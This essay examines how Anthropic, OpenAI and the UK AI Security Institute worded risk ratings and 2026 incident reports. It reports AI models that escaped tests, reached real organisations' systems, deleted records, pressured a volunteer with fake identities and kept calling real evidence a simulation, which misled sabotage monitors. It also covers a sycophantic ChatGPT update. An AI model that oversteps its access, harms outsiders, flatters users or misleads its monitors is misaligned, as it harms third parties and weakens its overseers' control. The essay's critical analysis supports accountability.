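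Anthropic conceded several of these points in the report's list of limitations and by including a review of the assessment by its own model, Claude. That review raised the concern that Anthropic knows what its tests measure and may have trained its models to do well on them. Mowshowitz complains that the company concedes such objections and then keeps its conclusions. This seems only partly fair. Anthropic kept its individual claims but raised the overall risk rating because of its doubts, and the overall rating is a reasonable place to account for an objection that affects many claims. His complaint is stronger against the statement that the arguments still support "very low", because the concessions appear not to have affected that statement.

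### Informing or concealing

Anthropic's change does fairly well on the signs that distinguish an informative hedge from a concealing one. The wording wasn't boilerplate, because the company had used "very low" in several documents and then stopped. Anthropic also gave a reason, although "recent cybersecurity incidents" is much less specific than its explanation for biological weapons. A better reason would have named the claim that the incidents weakened, which was probably the one about covert capabilities.

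The change also went against Anthropic's interest in looking safe. It came in a report that disclosed several embarrassing mistakes, including training errors, and Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic did not have to reveal much of this. But the admission may not have hurt the company much. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic also softened the admission by keeping "very low" as the rating that the arguments support, which could reassure customers even as critics noted the change to "low".

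The rating's biggest weakness is that it is unclear what outcome could contradict it. Anthropic could have added a narrower prediction that could be checked, such as how many serious unauthorised actions it expected to find in its own records before the next report.

A reader can reasonably conclude that Anthropic was less confident in its case for safety in August than in February, by enough to change its published risk rating. This is useful information about residual risk that none of the report's test scores provide. But the reader can't tell whether the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold, or whether it was now closer to 0.01% or 1%.

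Anthropic can also decide what "low" covers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz observes that the company can change its policy at any time, so the arrangement rests on trust. Its ratings also rest on trust, because its next report could call the risk "low" even if it had risen again, as happened with "very low" in April.

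## Hedges and counts in incident reports

Claims in incident reports are easier to check than Anthropic's description of a risk as "low", which no event is likely to prove wrong. Incident reports describe things that have already happened, so a later investigation can show what they got wrong. Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, all published such reports between July and October 2026. If hedges are informative, the statements that later needed correcting should mostly be hedged ones. This is only a small test, because readers see only the errors that were found and published, usually by the company itself.

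### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found them after reviewing 141,006 test runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". The company said the post reflected its current understanding and promised to update it if details changed.

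On 9 September, Anthropic published a much longer analysis, which added a fourth incident and explained the first three differently.

| Anthropic's statement in July | What it wrote in September | Specific hedge in July |
|---|---|---|
| There were three incidents | There were four | None |
| The earliest dated to April | One dated to January | None |
| Claude believed that what it first encountered was part of a simulation | Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs | None |
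| In the most serious case, Claude "obtained access to" a database | Claude downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | None |
| The incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment | Claude's behaviour showed two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness | "We believe", and a remark that the distinction is not perfectly sharp |
| More advanced models may respond better, since only the newest stopped once it saw that its target was real | The newest model's stopping may have been luck | A warning that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison |

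Four of these six statements had no hedge of their own. They are in the table because Anthropic revised or qualified them, so they can't show how reliable its unhedged statements were in general. Other unhedged details from July, such as the 15 outside systems that installed a malicious package in one incident, did not change.

The exact figure of 141,006 probably did most to make the search look complete. It was the number of runs Anthropic had reviewed, but the company had used an AI agent to find those runs, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while collecting material for METR, and found the fourth incident among them. In September it described the original group as transcripts "in which we believed Claude could have obtained internet access".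 The words "we believed" would have been a useful hedge in July, because the mistake was in identifying which runs had internet access.

The one clue readers had in July was that Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified all three incidents the next day, which is very fast for so many runs. But it did not say how it had selected the runs or how many incidents its search might miss.

The note about "current understanding" warned readers that something might change, but it did not show which statements were weakest. It applied equally to the number of incidents, Claude's state of mind and the name of a benchmark, which Anthropic corrected on 3 August.

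Anthropic's claim about Claude's beliefs most needed a hedge, because the company had based it on the model's written reasoning, in which Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. For the September analysis, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had seen during its incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

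"Obtained access to" is general enough to cover both a model that only looked at a database and one that also deleted records from it. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic knew about the deletions in July and chose the milder description, or found out later.

The hedge about newer models worked well because Anthropic identified a conclusion that really was uncertain and gave the reason for doubting it. When Anthropic later re-ran the newest model from points in the original transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the new runs. But the conclusion may still be partly right. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

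### A search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

The size of the search shows how widely Anthropic looked, but not how many incidents the search would miss. The search also found all four known incidents, which is better evidence but still weak. A search that misses half of all such incidents would find all four about one time in 16 (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it designed the search, and new ones might look different.

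In the same analysis, Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims to be in a simulation. The wider search did find that incident, but similar claims in other transcripts could mislead Claude as a reviewer.

The qualifier "of similar or worse severity" allowed for less serious cases, but some readers overlooked it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had "found no additional cases beyond these four", a much stronger claim. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of less serious behaviour, including a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved the websites of US government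 agencies. These disclosures are consistent with the September statement but contradict the magazine's version of it.

In October, Anthropic wrote that the cases "identified to date in these categories had minimal real-world impact". This claim is more carefully limited than the July count, since it covers only cases known by then in four categories of behaviour. "Minimal" is harder to interpret, because Anthropic made the judgment and did not name the organisations, so outsiders can't easily ask them whether they agree. Anthropic also called the behaviour "significantly less severe" than the earlier incidents. This sets only a loose upper limit, since in one of those incidents a model had deleted a company's records.

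### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) called its disclosure of 21 July "preliminary findings". It attributed the attack to a combination of models, "including GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model". The word "including" leaves the number of models open, and "pre-release" suggests that OpenAI planned to release the second model. Fortune (2026) described this as a vague list that had raised concerns. On 28 July, OpenAI said the unnamed model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

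OpenAI's clarification caused a new misunderstanding. The company wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. Fortune summarised this as meaning that none of the models was intended for public release, although it noted in the same sentence that GPT-5.6 Sol had come out that month. OpenAI's statement was compatible with Sol's release, because a model that is already public isn't planned for upcoming release. But a reader who remembered only the gist of Fortune's summary would have wrongly believed that none of the models was meant for the public.

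In its 28 July update, OpenAI also reported that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and it described what they had done with each one. It then mentioned "a few accounts" that models had accessed in other tests. OpenAI was exact about the incident it had investigated most, so in this case its vagueness about the others probably did reflect thinner knowledge. It also wrote that it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic used a similar qualifier in September, and in both cases there had been less serious activity. Readers should probably expect such activity whenever a company limits a denial by severity.

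In the original disclosure, OpenAI wrote without hedging that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", but it didn't say when. Hugging Face had announced the attack the week before and had already begun containing it when the two companies made contact. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI noticed the activity before or after that announcement, which matters for judging how quickly it would notice another escape.

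### The AI Security Institute's report

AISI had given the models internet access for its tests, so its incident was not an escape. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data transfers, and a week later AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, a model used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

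AISI also stated how many runs each of the two models involved had completed, so readers can calculate separate rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, reports that Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs, a less flattering figure than "10 of 122". AISI's count had held up for 11 weeks by then. A reader who remembered only "10 of 122" would underestimate the rate by more than half.

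AISI explained that its 19 actions were not 19 separate incidents, since most came from one sustained effort by one agent. The same events can be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. Anthropic's three July incidents took place over six runs. Anyone comparing totals between organisations would first have to find out what each one counted.

AISI was more cautious than Anthropic about what the models had believed. It wrote that it could not be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real, and that the evidence so far was mixed. Five days earlier, Anthropic had stated what Claude believed in its own incidents, one of which also involved Mythos 5. AISI's hedge still looked right in September, when Anthropic regretted its claim. The incidents were different, so the comparison is imperfect. But AISI may have found it easier to leave the question open because it had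 not built the model and had less reason to protect its reputation.

AISI reported that its investigation had not identified any harm. The blogger Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that no real-world harm resulted "to the best of our knowledge". AISI also acknowledged that some actions had a "limited real-world effect", and in October Anthropic wrote that the actions had "impacted real people and organizations". These statements are consistent only if harm means more than impact. The volunteer who had to deal with the fake identities was certainly affected, but AISI's public summary doesn't define harm, so readers can't tell from it whether that counts.

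AISI was still looking for similar behaviour in older tests when it published. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had so far scanned about 40,000 past transcripts. "So far" is a more useful hedge than a general note about current understanding, because readers can see from it that the search is unfinished and the count could rise.

### A gap that nobody had noticed

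A hedge can express only the doubts its author has. When Anthropic rated one kind of biological risk "very low" in February 2026, it hadn't yet discovered a gap in its filters for some contractors' conversations, so readers couldn't have detected the problem from the wording. The gap lasted about 11 months and affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on rud.is, explains that the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged.

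Stating the assumption might have helped. If Anthropic had called the risk very low "provided that the filters run on all traffic", a reviewer could have asked how it knew that they did. The condition would not have shown whether Anthropic had private doubts, but it would have identified something to check.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had a language model search the conversations it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It added that serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated use, which makes the result more reassuring. If Anthropic had kept the transcripts and the misses were independent, even a search that caught only one relevant exchange in ten would almost certainly flag someone who had 50 of them (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995). But the misses might not be independent, because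 a person who disguised their purpose well could escape every time.

The August risk report also contains a better hedge about a different event, in which an AI agent deleted many jobs from a computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but admits it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. Readers learn what the company thinks, how weak the support is and why. Anthropic's July claim about Claude's beliefs would have been far better in this form.

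### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it had made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote the following month that the update had done well in its standard tests and that users in a small trial had liked it, but that some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update based on the measured results. It later judged that it should have given the testers' impressions more weight.

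This case supports the premise that numbers can leave out people's doubts, but it has little bearing on whether readers can find those doubts in published wording. The testers were giving colleagues a qualitative judgment before a decision and had no customers to reassure. The public learned of their unease only after the update had failed, so nobody outside the company had a hedge to interpret.

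The testers' warning was also vague, even to the colleagues who heard it. The testers worried more about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy as such, and "slightly off" could have described many harmless changes. The case is memorable because they turned out to be right. To know how much weight such comments deserve, OpenAI would also need to count the updates that felt off to testers but caused no trouble.

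### Reasons for leaving things out

Organisations often have good reasons to be vague about incidents. In October, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations because they had asked it to and because details could expose weaknesses in their systems. In July it had withheld most of its transcripts for similar reasons. OpenAI did not name the flawed third-party software in its first disclosure, but named it a week later.

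These reasons explain some omissions better than others. Protecting a victim can require leaving out its name and the technical details of the attack, but rarely the number of cases, when they happened or whether a model deleted anything. If a company cites confidentiality but is also vague about such basic facts, there is probably another explanation.

An unfinished investigation is a good reason for missing facts. Anthropic published its first report a week after starting its review, and AISI published a week after detecting its incident. Waiting for the fuller analysis would have prevented most of the mistakes in Anthropic's July report, but also delayed the company's call for other developers to check their own tests by six weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the in-depth analysis as still under way on 31 August. Publishing early was probably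 the right choice. But haste doesn't excuse the claim about Claude's beliefs, since writing that Claude's reasoning "described" the internet as a simulation would have taken no extra time.

Commercial courtesy is a weaker reason. Irregular, the company that ran the tests in which Anthropic's July incidents occurred, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it waited for its customers to comment publicly before publishing its own account, out of respect for their processes. This may have prevented contradictory announcements, but it also meant the public heard the developers' versions first.

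Outside reviewers can check some of what the public doesn't see. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. OpenAI arranged a joint review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and said the two would publish their terms and scope along with their findings. Readers can then judge whether the reviewers could have found a missed incident.

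A company can also disclose how much it is leaving out. In its August risk report, Anthropic left some weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public version to keep them out of search results and future models' training data. According to rud.is, it also listed ten measures for protecting its models from theft and redacted its caveats about six of them, without identifying which six. Readers can tell from the count that Anthropic has reservations about more than half of the measures, without an attacker learning much.
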